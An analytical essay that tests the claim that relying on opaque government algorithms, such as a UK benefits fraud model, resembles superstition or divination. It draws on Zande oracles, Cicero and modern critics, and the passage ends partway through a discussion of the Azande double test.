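# Opaque government algorithms compared with superstition: the argument and its limits

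## What an opaque decision system is, and what counts as superstition

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who may enter the country and which claims look fraudulent. Officials often cannot see how the software reaches a result, and the people affected usually see even less. Some critics compare relying on such software with divination, which means reading signs such as animal entrails or the fall of cards to learn hidden or future facts. In their view, an official who follows an unexplained risk score behaves much like a ruler who follows an oracle. Several key words in this comparison have more than one meaning.

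### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, an official decision about a person. Canada's federal government regulates such software through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes software that estimates the probability of fraud, recommends approving or refusing a benefit, or gives an officer a score for a client, even if the officer makes the final decision. The Directive does not cover a program that only turns away applicants below a minimum age of 18 set by regulation, because the program replaces no judgement. For the comparison with divination, a wider definition that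 includes such simple checks works better, because officials can trust a badly written rule as blindly as a badly trained model.

In a rule-based system, people write the rules for each decision in advance. For instance, the program refuses a claim if declared income exceeds a limit. A learned model is built from past cases instead. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), non-binding guidance on the EU's AI Act, describe a common method called supervised learning. Developers give a program many past cases, each labelled with the correct answer. The program finds a pattern that links the details of the cases to the labels, then applies it to new cases. Fraud detection is one of the Commission's examples.

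Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, shows what finding a pattern amounts to. The model multiplies each feature of a claim (x) by a weight (w), adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the probabilities fit the past labels as closely as possible. The agency then picks a threshold, say 0.8, and sends every claim with a higher probability to an investigator. If a recent change of bank account gets a high weight, that weight comes from the records, including any errors and prejudices in them, and not from a rule that someone wrote. A person can still read ten weights, but larger models may combine thousands of decision trees or millions of weights, and reading those one by one explains very little.

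The legal distinction between simple software and AI is a separate question, and it is disputed. The AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Yet the European Commission counts "expert systems" that draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by specialists as AI, while it excludes some uses of logistic regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, that logistic regression falls within the Act when an agency uses it to judge eligibility for public assistance. The classification determines which legal duties apply, but it has no bearing on whether an official understands the output or whether anyone has checked it.

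A British system for flagging fraud combines these parts. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning model uses the details of each claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. An employee then reviews the evidence for high-scoring requests and approves or declines them without seeing the score.

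### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque, or a black box, when the people who use it or are subject to its decisions cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, which call for different remedies: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the complexity of learned models.

Some systems are opaque because an agency chooses to keep them secret. DWP withholds the design of its model, the data behind it and even its name, under an exemption in Britain's freedom of information law. An agency can argue that fraudsters would exploit the details. Big Brother Watch counters in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model profiled around a million people in a year, with statistically significant bias, and that the department went to court to keep details of its data risks from the public.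 Whoever is right, disclosure would end this kind of opacity, and it need not be public. Canada's directive, as it stood in 2024, reserved the government's right to inspect and test the proprietary systems it uses, and to let outside auditors do the same.

A decision system can remain opaque even after its source code is disclosed, because most claimants and most caseworkers lack the expertise to understand the code. Training can help, as can a trusted expert who reads the code on their behalf. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires both staff training and outside review for systems with larger effects on people.

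Learned models can be too complex for even experts to explain. A developer may have access to every weight of a large model and still be unable to explain a particular refusal in terms a person could follow. Canada's duty to give people a "meaningful explanation" of a decision is hardest to meet in this case, because the developer has no such explanation to disclose.

Opacity also depends on a person's role. DWP mixes requests picked by the model with a randomly chosen control group, and deliberately does not tell its caseworkers which are which. A caseworker who knew that a computer had singled out a request might find it suspicious for that reason alone. Withholding this information makes the human review more independent and allows a fair test of the model.

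### Superstition, magic, divination and folk belief

Writers on strange beliefs use their terms loosely. *The Uncanny*, an article in a psychotherapy journal, notes that researchers have variously classed belief in witches as paranormal, supernatural, magical and superstitious. A belief can also be false without being a superstition. Some people think dolphins are fish, an example Ze Hong of the University of Macau discusses in *Divination* (2025), but nobody would call them superstitious for it.

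A narrower definition fits the dispute about government software. Superstition is trust in a practice that does not do what it is supposed to do, sustained by something other than results, such as habit, authority, comfort or the appeal of the idea. For example, healers in many parts of the world used bloodletting for centuries, although it generally did little good and often did harm. One explanation Hong reports is that people have a strong intuition that illness should improve when something bad leaves the body. Under this definition, anyone who calls a practice superstition has to show that it fails.

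People perform magic to make something happen and practise divination to find something out. Magic also differs from witchcraft, at least among the Azande of central Africa. According to *Witchcraft*, an anthropological article about them, a sorcerer can perform a rite meant to kill a neighbour, though the rite will not kill, whereas a witch's power exists only in other people's beliefs. Folk belief, the loosest of these terms, covers whatever a community passes on without scientific backing, and some of it is true.

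The standard example of divination is the Zande poison oracle, which the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the late 1920s. One of his photographs, in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, shows an operator holding open a fowl's beak and pouring in the poison, called *benge*, while a questioner addresses the poison. He might ask it to kill the bird if a certain man has committed adultery and to spare it if he is innocent. Azande consulted the oracle away from their homes to keep the consultation secret and avoid witchcraft. The museum's record of another photograph describes *benge* as a strychnine-type poison from the root of a creeper, and the oracle as the highest authority in Zande affairs. Azande often repeated the test with the question reversed, and they had explanations ready for verdicts that turned out wrong.

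Hong separates two senses of "divination". The narrow sense is a systematic ritual for reading signs in which people believe some divine agency is at work. This excludes tarot, palm reading and the Chinese *Yijing*, none of which requires a god. The broad sense covers any cultural practice for obtaining information, if the practice looks implausible by the standards of present science. Outsiders make that judgement. The Azande did not divide the world into natural and supernatural parts, and Evans-Pritchard found that they saw witchcraft as an everyday nuisance that provoked anger rather than awe. Even their poison oracle may fit the broad sense better, since the questioner speaks to the poison rather than to a god.

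Predictions of a baby's sex show the limits of the broad sense. Ultrasound is nearly always right and rests on known physics and biology, so nobody calls it divination. A popular Chinese method calculates the sex from the mother's age and the month of conception. Hong counts this as divination because there is no known way for those two numbers to determine the sex. Other people go by the mother's food cravings. Neither method does better than chance, but cravings could conceivably have a biological link to the child's sex, so Hong calls that an unsupported folk method instead. The label therefore depends on whether a plausible mechanism connects the sign to the outcome, not on how often the predictions are right.

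Only the broad sense could cover software. No official believes that a god speaks through a fraud score, and the anthropologist Matthew Gwynfryn Thomas, who makes the comparison in Sapiens' *The Age of Digital Divination*, grants that there may be nothing supernatural about predictive programs. He defines divination more loosely than either of Hong's definitions, as using something or someone to foretell the future or discover hidden information. That includes the poisoned chicken and the software that advises a judge on bail, but also a thermometer. The comparison is true under a definition this wide, but it tells us almost nothing. Hong and his co-author Joseph Henrich have a better neutral term, "epistemic technology", for any tool or method people use to get information they cannot observe directly. It covers oracles, ultrasound and fraud models without implying which of them work.

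Whether a program meets Hong's broad definition depends on the information it uses. A program that predicted fraud from the position of the planets at a claimant's birth would be divination, even if it ran on a modern computer. A model that looks for similarities between new claims and past frauds has at least a plausible basis, because people who cheat in the same way may file similar claims.

### Four hard cases

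Doctors had prescribed aspirin for some seventy years when the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances that promote pain and fever. Their earlier trust in aspirin was not superstition, because the drug did what they expected. Its action was also plausible, since a swallowed chemical can clearly affect the body even if nobody knows how.

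Defenders of divination made this argument in antiquity. In Cicero's treatise on divination, written in 44 BC, his brother Quintus argues that the practice should be judged by its results, whatever their causes. Lazaro (2023), in *Algorithmic Divination*, recounts how Quintus appealed to medicinal plants and weather signs, which people rely on without knowing why they work, and finds almost the same reasoning among enthusiasts for big data. Quintus's principle is respectable, and modern philosophers known as reliabilists hold a version of it. They argue that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable process, even one that nobody can explain. But Quintus's evidence was weak, because he collected predictions that had come true, which prove little without a count of the failures and an estimate of how often a guess would have done as well. Aspirin meets this standard because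 researchers can compare patients who take it with similar patients who do not.

Hong quotes the classicist Sarah Johnston, who asks whether it is divination to expect rain from a dark cloud. By his test it is not, because clouds produce rain, whereas an owl seen by day has no plausible link to the political revolt that an ancient diviner might predict from it. A modern weather forecast is a black box to nearly everyone who hears it, because they lack the expertise to understand how it was made. But anyone can check it by counting how many days were wet out of a hundred on which the forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. If the number is close to 70, the forecaster's percentages are reliable. The forecast also doesn't affect the weather, so the outcome can be observed on all hundred days.

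The procedure for casting a horoscope is open to inspection, and anyone can learn it. An astrologer takes a date, time and place of birth, works out where the planets stood, and looks up the traditional meanings. Johannes Kepler, who helped to found modern astronomy, wrote more than 800 horoscopes and could calculate the planets' positions as well as anyone of his time. Even with accurate positions, a horoscope lacks a plausible link between them and a person's life, and good evidence that its predictions beat guesswork. Publishing the full method provides neither. Likewise, a benefits agency that publishes its source code but never checks its error rate still lacks good evidence that its decisions are accurate.

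Suppose an agency buys a model that ranks claimants by fraud risk, and no one ever compares the ranking with what the claimants turn out to have done. The model has not been validated, meaning that no one has checked its predictions against outcomes in cases it was not built on. Success on the cases it was built on is poor evidence, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Trust in the score is therefore unsupported. This trust is not yet superstition, because the score might work, and it would probably not count as divination under Hong's test either. It becomes superstition if the score fails and officials keep trusting it for reasons unconnected with its results.

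A fraud score is harder to check than a forecast. Investigators look mostly at the claims the model flags, so frauds it misses may never be discovered, and a refused claimant has no chance to show that the payment would have been proper. The random control group in the DWP scheme partly solves this problem, because it sends employees some requests that the model did not choose. DWP reports that in 2024/25 the model was around three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives an estimated saving of £4.4 million from the model's use since May 2022. The model is secret but has been tested, so its secrecy alone does not show that relying on it is superstition.

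The test measures the model against the decisions of DWP employees, who can be wrong. A ratio of three also doesn't show how many honest people the model flags. If employees found fraud in 2 of every 100 randomly chosen requests, they would find it in 6 of every 100 picked by a model three times as effective, and the other 94 claimants would have been wrongly suspected.

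## The comparison stated as an argument, and who makes it

### Cicero's two brothers

Cicero wrote his treatise on divination as a debate in which his brother Quintus defends the practice and Cicero himself, as Marcus, attacks it. Quintus's principle that results matter more than causes rests on two ideas, which Lazaro, a scholar of law and society at the Catholic University of Louvain, discusses under their Latin names. *Observatio* is the record, kept over centuries, of which signs came before which events. *Eventa* are the outcomes, above all the predictions that came true. Earlier sceptics had asked whether Jupiter really ordered the crow to croak on the left and the raven on the right. Quintus says they should stop asking. He includes frogs among his own weather signs and says they are hardly ever wrong about coming rain.

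Some Roman diviners inspected the organs of sacrificed animals. Marcus first questions their record, asking how long the supposed observations lasted and how the diviners agreed that one cleft in a liver meant danger and another meant profit. Some of the reported successes may have been accidents, and others may have been made up. He then asks what natural connection a cleft in a liver could have with finding treasure, or "a petty addition to my purse". He doesn't object to doctors forecasting the course of an illness from the pulse, or to pilots expecting a storm when dolphins make for harbour, because those signs have natural causes that reason can trace.

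Quintus does have a theory. As a follower of the Stoics, he believes the universe is a connected whole in which time unwinds like a cable. A trained observer can read the signs of coming events without seeing their causes, which only the gods know.

Lazaro compares Quintus to a line from Eric Siegel and Thomas Davenport's *Predictive Analytics* (2013), a popular guide: "It just needs to work; prediction trumps explanation." Five years earlier Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, had announced that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". The attitude is the same as Quintus's, but data analysts have no theory of cosmic sympathy to explain why their correlations hold. However, Quintus had only his stories as evidence, while data analysts can test a correlation on cases that were not used to build the model.

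Marcus's question can still be asked about credit scoring. Lazaro lists typos in text messages, the fonts on a device, the time someone takes to fill in an online form, and even battery level among the data that can correlate with a person's credit history. It is easy to invent a reason why battery level might be related to repaying a loan (perhaps people who let their phones run down also forget their bills), and certainly easier than inventing one for the liver. But the explanation comes after the correlation, and a lender can use the score whether or not the explanation is true.

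### Four claims that critics run together

Critics who call software an oracle often move between four resemblances without saying so. These are the method of prediction, the trust people place in it, what the procedure does for the official who uses it, and how people behave when a system judges them. Evidence for one resemblance does little to support the others.

The claim about method is that diviners and predictive models both go from sign to outcome without a causal account. The sociologist Elena Esposito has developed this version in detail. *Omens and algorithms* (Kahn 2018), a response to one of her lectures, reports her view that scientists want to know why something happens, whereas people who use divination or predictive algorithms are concerned only with what will happen. Rulers once asked diviners when to go to war, and agencies now use algorithms to predict which claims are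 fraudulent. Esposito also sees a deep difference. Ancient diviners assumed that the future already existed and that the gods could see it, so their predictions had to be true. An algorithm's predictions need only be accurate on the data available to it, and they cannot show what will happen once people act on them.

Matthew Gwynfryn Thomas makes the same claim about method in Sapiens. Presumably nothing connects a trail of snail mucus with the risk of heart disease, he writes, and much of current AI likewise has no causal model of the world. But the snail's trail has no link to heart disease, whereas a correlation in a large set of records may well reflect a cause that nobody has traced. If recent changes of bank account go with fraud, the likely reason is that thieves redirect payments, and the prediction can succeed even though the model contains no concept of theft. Lazaro concedes that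 the link between data and events now has to meet more constraints than the link between omens and events ever did, and that this justifies stronger claims to truth. He mentions safeguards against spurious correlations, and training methods that treat some kinds of error as more costly than others. The claim about method is therefore true of many models, but it is a weak criticism by itself, because before 1971 doctors also prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked.

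The claim about trust, that belief in the procedure survives its failures, is more serious. For *Reducing the contingency of the world*, Larsson and Viktorelius (2022) observed a system in use during fieldwork on a project to save fuel on cargo ships. A model learned from past voyages and weather how a ship would behave, then advised the crew on propulsion. One developer told customers the product was "automagic" and a crystal ball. A data science manager disliked such talk because customers who thought of the system as hocus-pocus expected too much of it. The model's estimates often contradicted the crew's experience. When predictions disappointed, people sometimes blamed the model's design, but they often gave other reasons, such as someone using the tool incorrectly. They also worried about spoofing, in which an attacker feeds in false data that appears to come from a trusted source.

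Larsson and Viktorelius recognised this pattern from the anthropology of magic. Practitioners know that magic sometimes fails, and they blame a mistake in the ritual, a misreading of the oracle, or counter-magic by an enemy. The data experts on the project had also become "sort of ritual experts", who translated the ship's problems into numbers and the numbers back into advice.

However, an excuse can be correct. A model trained without data on a certain kind of storm will predict badly in one, and its developers can confirm this by adding such data and testing again. Larsson and Viktorelius accept that many errors of machine learning have scientific explanations and that people can evaluate its results systematically, and they say neither is true of magic. They deny that machine learning's outputs are as arbitrary as those of bone oracles, and they judge it better equipped to reduce uncertainty.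 Their fieldwork concerns one commercial project, where a shipowner can compare the forecast with the fuel the ship burned. It shows that people make the same kinds of excuses for software as for divination, but not that these excuses keep a useless system in use.

Thomas lists further reasons why trust might persist. Failed predictions often go unreported, and companies that sell predictions have an incentive to play down their mistakes. A prediction seems cheap compared with its possible benefit, such as a warning of a heart attack. Non-specialists can't easily check either practice and mostly rely on what others tell them. These reasons are plausible, but he doesn't follow any particular system through a failure. Lazaro relies on the Roman case, where the rules for reading signs were so complicated that a wrong prediction reflected badly on the interpreter and never on the gods.

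In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That’s bad news*, an essay for The Economist, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) describes how a prediction can avoid being proved wrong without anyone making excuses for it. Suppose hiring software rates someone as unemployable, and most companies use similar software. Nobody hires that person, so the prediction appears right, and nobody will ever learn whether they would have been an excellent employee. Véliz likens such self-fulfilling predictions to perfect crimes. This is a better reason for worry than a developer's excuses, because even an honest evaluator would find no errors in the records. But it applies only where the decision prevents the outcome that would test the prediction, and an agency can still test its predictions by letting some cases through at random.

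Véliz is mainly interested in the claim about function, that the procedure takes responsibility off the person who decides. She argues that AI plays the same political role as oracles and astrologers because it presents "contestable value-laden decisions as facts". She regards predictions as closer to commands than to descriptions. Roman authorities at various times banned prophecies of the emperor's death because these tended to end in his murder.

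A fraud threshold is an example of what she means by a value-laden decision. An agency that investigates every claim scoring above 0.8 has decided how many honest people it is willing to investigate for each fraud it catches. With a threshold of 0.9, it would investigate fewer of them but miss more fraud. The data can't determine which threshold is right, because that depends on how bad it is to accuse an innocent person. If the agency then tells a claimant only that the system flagged the claim, the claimant doesn't learn that people chose the threshold, or who they were.

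Véliz concedes that the methods of AI are "vastly different" from those of earlier prophets. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Prophecy*, a review of her book on the subject, Greek soothsayers lacked even the concept of probability. Delphi is also an odd model for a fraud score. Lazaro notes that ancient writers distinguished the technical reading of signs, such as those in an animal's liver, from inspired speech, such as the Delphic priestess's, and he compares software mainly with the technical kind. The mismatch does little to weaken Véliz's argument, which is about how rulers use a verdict and would hold for almost any way of producing one.

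Lazaro makes the claim about function too. He quotes the remark that data now serve the purpose omens once did, to "immunize decision-making against failure". He also cites a finding that AI lending systems discriminate about 40 per cent less than human loan officers do. He thinks this largely justifies the systems' appeal, but adds that a reputation for objectivity makes their remaining errors harder to expose. Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford have made a related case about the companies that build AI. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer uses the term "ostensive detachment" for the appearance that a verdict comes from the procedure and not from anyone with an interest in it. None of this depends on the algorithm being opaque, because an official can deflect blame just as well with a published table of points.

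The claim about conduct, that people develop rituals in response to systems they can't understand, has the least support. The political scientist José Marichal (2025), in *We Aren't Ready to Live in a World of Algorithmic Enchantment*, compares swiping on a phone to saying a prayer for each bead of a rosary. He describes watching doorbell cameras and shaming dissenters online as "habits of purification" that protect people from an uncertain world. He is interpreting modern life with phones and social media, not public administration, and he gives no evidence that people expect swiping to influence officials. He also acknowledges that many scholars, most famously Bruno Latour, reject the contrast between an enchanted past and a disenchanted present.

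A version that applied to official decisions would need people who act on guesses about what a system rewards. Suppose a loan applicant hears that battery level affects credit scores, and charges her phone before she applies. This is a sensible adjustment if the lender uses battery level and a ritual if it doesn't, and she can't tell which because the system is secret. People who apply for benefits may well do something similar, but none of these critics documents it.

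### From the resemblances to a conclusion about authority

The critics mostly leave it to the reader to get from these resemblances to a conclusion about government. To say that a decision has authority is to say that the person it concerns has reason to accept it as justified, apart from the fact that the state can enforce it. With that in place, the argument can run as follows:

1. An official decision about a person has authority only if officials have good grounds for it and somebody answers for it.
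2. Good grounds consist either of an account of why the facts support the decision, or of evidence that the method usually gets such cases right.
3. An opaque system supplies no such account, because it links signs to outcomes and nobody can say why.
4. Officials don't have the evidence either, because their trust in the system doesn't depend on its results and they explain its failures away.
5. Officials treat the output as the system's verdict and not as their own, so nobody answers for it.
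6. Decisions made in this way therefore lack authority.

The list omits the claim about conduct because the conclusion doesn't need it. The claim helps to answer the objection that people show they accept these decisions by going along with them. Someone who charges her phone in the hope of a better score is going along with the system, but she hasn't accepted that its decisions are justified.

The argument depends most on the premise about trust. Without it, a defender can argue as Quintus did, with much better evidence than he had. The DWP, for example, can cite its test against random selection. The second premise accepts this kind of evidence about results, so the lack of a causal account no longer matters. The premise about trust also makes the comparison specifically one with superstition.

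The critics offer the least direct evidence for the premise that officials keep trusting a failing system. They support it with an analogy, a Roman treatise and a shipping project whose observers concluded that machine learning works better than magic. Whether officials do keep trusting such a system is a question of fact about particular agencies, and the answer may well differ between a tax office and a police force, so the argument can't justify condemning opaque systems as a class.

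A critic might use the weaker premise that an agency has never checked its system. This is much easier to establish, and it shows that the agency has poor grounds for trusting the system, but not that its trust is superstition.

One practical reply to the premise that opaque systems give no account is that developers can add explanations, but an essay in Eurozine about the history of black boxes gives a reason for caution. A program published in 2016 could identify a bird in a photograph and add that it was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. One system identified the bird and passed the name to a second, which chose a suitable description. The explanation read like a report of how the program had reached its answer, but it was not one. An official who repeated such an explanation to a claimant would be giving a reason that had played no part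 in the decision.

Under the premise about responsibility, a decision can lack authority even when the system is accurate. This is also the easiest problem for an agency to fix, by naming an official who must examine the case and defend the outcome. Thomas allows for this when he says that predictive tools of every kind work best when they add to human judgement instead of replacing it. But naming an official changes nothing if that official approves every output without reading the file.

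Some critics would reject the second premise and say that a public decision needs reasons however good the method's record is. Véliz leans this way. She objects that people can't contest a verdict based on pattern-matching instead of clear criteria, and that forecasting a person's future like the weather treats them as an object with no say. Bernard Bell, a legal scholar who has asked whether "automated sorcerers" are replacing bureaucrats, is also concerned with the reasons that officials owe the public. This version of the argument would hold even if the method were perfectly accurate, but it doesn't really need the comparison with divination, because a lottery or a judge who gives no reasons is open to the same objection as a diviner who is always right.

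Thomas and Lazaro also point out that software can be worse than divination because its mistakes can affect more people. A diviner's mistake usually harms one person, a family or a small community, whereas a government can apply the same faulty model to everybody at once. If the training data reflect past prejudice, the model can spread that prejudice across a whole country.

### The objection to the word "superstition"

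Anthropologists have good reason to distrust the word "superstition". Larsson and Viktorelius recount how James Frazer, who wrote in the late nineteenth century and did no fieldwork, placed magic below religion on a scale of social evolution. Edward Tylor regarded magical practices in his own day as "survivals", leftovers that no longer had a function. In this scheme, a "primitive mindset" gave way to religion and finally to science. The scheme suited European empires that claimed to be civilising the people they ruled, and missionaries and colonial officials applied the word "superstition" to practices they wanted to stamp out.

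The scheme was also wrong about the people it ranked. Bronisław Malinowski found that Trobriand islanders in the Pacific used magic to protect long sea voyages, but they also took ordinary precautions and sailed carefully. The Azande, whom Evans-Pritchard studied, blamed witchcraft when a granary collapsed and killed people, but they also knew that termites had eaten through the supports.

Likening a minister to a Zande elder in order to shame the minister has the same problem, because it relies on the reader's contempt for the elder. Larsson and Viktorelius also complain that writers on technology use words like "magic" and "superstition" too loosely. The sociologist Richard Stivers, for instance, applies both words to technology because people expect too much of it. Larsson and Viktorelius reply that unrealistic expectations are part of being human.

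Lazaro asks for symmetry, an idea he takes from Latour and the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro. By this principle, scholars should neither dismiss indigenous practices as illusory or irrational nor defend them by pointing out how much they resemble science. Divination and data analysis are both presented as ways to produce true knowledge, so scholars can ask of each how a verdict comes to count as true and what would make people doubt it.

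Diviners sometimes compare well with agencies. The Azande put a reversed question to their oracle, and Lazaro cites Ze Hong and Joseph Henrich's observation that many forms of divination similarly require repetition to rule out chance. An agency that runs a claim through its model once and never checks the answer has a weaker procedure, on paper, than the Azande had.

But symmetry limits the argument about authority. Lazaro wants to distance himself from the old debate about which practices are rational. A critic who declines to say whether clefts in a liver predict treasure can't use divination to show that something is wrong with a fraud score. To make the comparison, the critic has to judge that the diviner's method fails, and to be fair must test both practices the same way, by counting how often their predictions come true.

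The critics' best reply is to keep that test and choose their examples more carefully. On the narrow definition, any people in any period can be superstitious. European doctors who bled their patients fit the definition, and so do the Romans whom Marcus mocks. Cicero held office as an augur, one of the priests who read signs for the state, and Lazaro describes him as someone who wanted to fight superstition while respecting religion. A critic who still finds the word too tainted can make the same argument without the insult by saying "unsupported trust" instead.

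### Whether talk of gods and oracles adds to the mystique

Ian Bogost, a media scholar and game designer, raised a different objection in *The Cathedral of Computation*, an essay that The Atlantic published in January 2015. He suggests replacing the word "algorithms" with "God" whenever somebody talks about them, to see whether the meaning changes. He thinks it usually doesn't. Headline writers announce that algorithms rule the world, and people talk about software with a devotion that they believe science has cured them of. Bogost argues that many critics do the same, and that even their efforts to enlighten the public about the power of algorithms can reveal "zealous devotion", because they take that power for granted.

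His explanation is that "algorithm" has become a shorthand that makes a sprawling arrangement sound like a single thing. He points out in *The Cathedral of Computation* that Google's search algorithm depends on data centres, air conditioners, security guards and financial markets. He prefers to think of algorithms as caricatures, which keep some of the logic of a complicated system and discard the rest. Michael Sacasas, in The Hedgehog Review's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, describes the two harms that Bogost fears. The first is that people come to see the effects of software as inevitable, so nobody takes responsibility for them. The second is that people treat its outputs as scripture, when it offers only one limited view of the world.

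Sacasas agrees with much of this but thinks Bogost relies on an Enlightenment picture of religion as the opposite of reason. He cites the historian David Noble, who traced a religious strain in Western technology back to medieval monasteries. Noble's history complicates Bogost's story of a scientific culture that has slipped back into faith, but it doesn't address the worry that calling software a god makes it seem more powerful.

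The Eurozine essay supports that worry from experience, since its writer admits to having mystified algorithms. In 2012 the writer quoted a report that one team's film-recommendation program for Netflix was a black box even to its developers. The report was fair, as a team member later confirmed that no one could fully understand the final version, which combined more than 800 models. But the writer was wrong to suggest that incomprehensible programs were new. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to them in 1976, and a decade later he described Globus, a simulation of the world economy with only about 10,000 lines of code, as incomprehensible too.

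Engineers have had decades to learn how to work with such systems. Aircraft have used electronic controls since the 1960s. For the parts most critical to safety, separate teams write different software that must give identical results for identical inputs, so pilots don't need to understand the code or have faith in it.

Critics who compare software with divination can answer Bogost, because they mean the comparison to undercut software's authority. Unlike an all-knowing god, a diviner is a person who charges clients for a technique that may not work. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously will ask who bought the system, who interprets its output and who benefits when the system is blamed. Those questions draw attention to the people hidden by the word "algorithm", as Bogost wanted.

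The reply works only if the audience hears the comparison as an insult, and many people don't. The developer on the shipping project called the product a crystal ball to sell it. In machine learning, as Véliz mentions, "oracle" is a technical term for a system that predicts perfectly. An official who reads that a fraud model is a modern oracle may become more impressed by it, unless the critic also says how often the model is wrong.

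## How belief in a failing method survives

Many peoples kept consulting oracles that could not have worked, and anthropologists disagree about why. Some think that accurate answers were never what clients mainly wanted, and that divination calmed people, settled disputes or lent authority to rulers. Hong quotes the anthropologist Holbraad, who objects that divination is "an astonishingly bad" technique for gaining information. Hong and Henrich (2021) reply in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* that most of the other benefits depend on people believing the verdicts. A Greek general could encourage his soldiers with a favourable sacrifice only because they thought sacrifices revealed something. Clients also choose between diviners as if accuracy mattered. Of 76 Yi and Wa villagers whom Hong and Henrich interviewed in southwest China, 96 per cent said some diviners were better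 than others. If clients did want correct answers, they must have kept consulting diviners despite receiving many wrong ones.

### Excuses for a wrong answer

Evans-Pritchard used the term "secondary elaboration" for the extra beliefs that let the Azande explain a wrong verdict and keep trusting the poison oracle. *When Rituals Fail* (Hong, 2025) reproduces his list of eight explanations. Each roughly matches an excuse that an agency could give when its software makes a mistake.

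| Zande explanation | Excuse for a software error | Can the agency test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gathered the wrong variety of poison | The developers trained the model on unsuitable data | Yes, by retraining it on better data and trying it on new cases |
| Someone broke a taboo | A caseworker typed in the wrong details | Yes, by correcting the details and running the case again |
| Witchcraft | An outsider tampered with the system | Yes, if the system logs every access |
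| The owners of the forest where the creeper grows were angry | The organisation that supplies the data changed its records | Yes, by comparing records from before and after the change |
| The poison was old | The model is out of date | Yes, by comparing error rates year by year |
| The ghosts were angry | The case was a freak, or outlier | Only if the agency defined outliers beforehand |
| Sorcery | Fraudsters learned how to fool the model | Partly, by checking whether errors rose among claims that fit the suspected trick |
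| Someone used an improper procedure | Staff set the wrong threshold or ignored the guidance | Yes, from a record of the settings |

When the Azande's poison oracle failed, somebody could almost always find a rule that somebody else had broken, because there were so many. Evans-Pritchard's book on the Azande, published in Portuguese as *Bruxaria, oráculos e magia*, describes these rules. Anyone who handled the poison had to avoid sex for about five days beforehand, and elephant meat, fish and two vegetables that turn sticky when cooked for three or four. Strong sunlight made the poison too powerful. Old men advised against using fully grown fowls because, they said, these died before the poison had time to hear the whole question.

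Excuses for a failed prediction can be rational. When Uranus departed from the orbit predicted by Newton's physics, astronomers kept the physics and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Hong uses this example to show that scientists protect their theories too. But the supposed planet had to be in a particular part of the sky, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. They later tried the same excuse when Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's predictions, but found no planet. Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a theory that replaced Newton's.

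An agency can also test its own excuses. Suppose it blames typing errors for 60 of the 100 honest claims that its model wrongly flagged last year. It can correct those 60 files and run them through the model again. If the model still flags 50 of them, typing errors explain only 10 of the mistakes. The Azande could not repeat a test on a dead fowl, and they seldom had an independent answer to a question such as adultery to compare with the verdict.

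People can also keep believing in a method by blaming its practitioners. Many Azande told Evans-Pritchard that most witch-doctors, the diviners who danced at public séances, were liars out for money. They doubted particular witch-doctors without concluding that the whole art was false. They checked important statements against the poison oracle, which they trusted more because no person controlled it. Edward Tylor described magicians who promised fine weather and, when a storm came, asked for a larger fee to perform stronger ceremonies. Similarly, a software supplier whose model has failed can offer an upgrade, and an agency that has lost faith in one supplier can buy much the same product from another.

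Some verdicts are so vague that they can't be proved wrong, so no one has to explain a failure. When King Croesus asked Delphi about invading Persia, he learned that a great empire would fall, which would be true whoever lost. But vague statements can also put clients off. Hong heard villagers of the Nuosu, a Yi people, complain about diviners whose statements could fit anybody, such as that the client had red clothes or suffered from headaches. A diviner therefore has to be precise enough to impress people and vague enough to avoid being proved wrong. Software can be very precise and still not be refuted by a single case, since a claim with a 40 per cent fraud score may or may not be fraudulent, just as a forecast chance of rain may or may not bring rain.

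Evans-Pritchard's list may make Zande belief look tidier than it was. In *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, Geschiere contrasts Evans-Pritchard's picture of a system that brought order with the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft stress. Anthropologists of Evans-Pritchard's time wanted to counter Western prejudice by showing that other cultures were coherent.

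### The double test

The Azande made excuses for the oracle's failures, but they also checked its answers. In a serious matter they put the question to a second fowl and reversed the meaning of its death. If the first fowl's death meant that a man had committed adultery, the second had to live to confirm it. If both died or both lived, there was no valid verdict.

Evans-Pritchard reports that fowls recovered from the poison about as often as they died. Suppose, then, that each bird has an even chance of dying and that the question makes no difference. The pair can come out in four equally likely ways:

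- The first dies and the second lives, which confirms guilt (25 per cent).
- The first lives and the second dies, which confirms innocence (25 per cent).
- Both die, which settles nothing (25 per cent).
- Both live, which settles nothing (25 per cent).

An oracle that kills each bird at random with a 50 per cent chance therefore passes the double test half the time. More generally, if the chance of death is d, the oracle passes with probability 2d(1 − d). Poison strong enough to kill nine birds in ten passes only 18 per cent of the time, and poison that kills every bird never passes. The test is good at exposing a batch that is much too strong or too weak.

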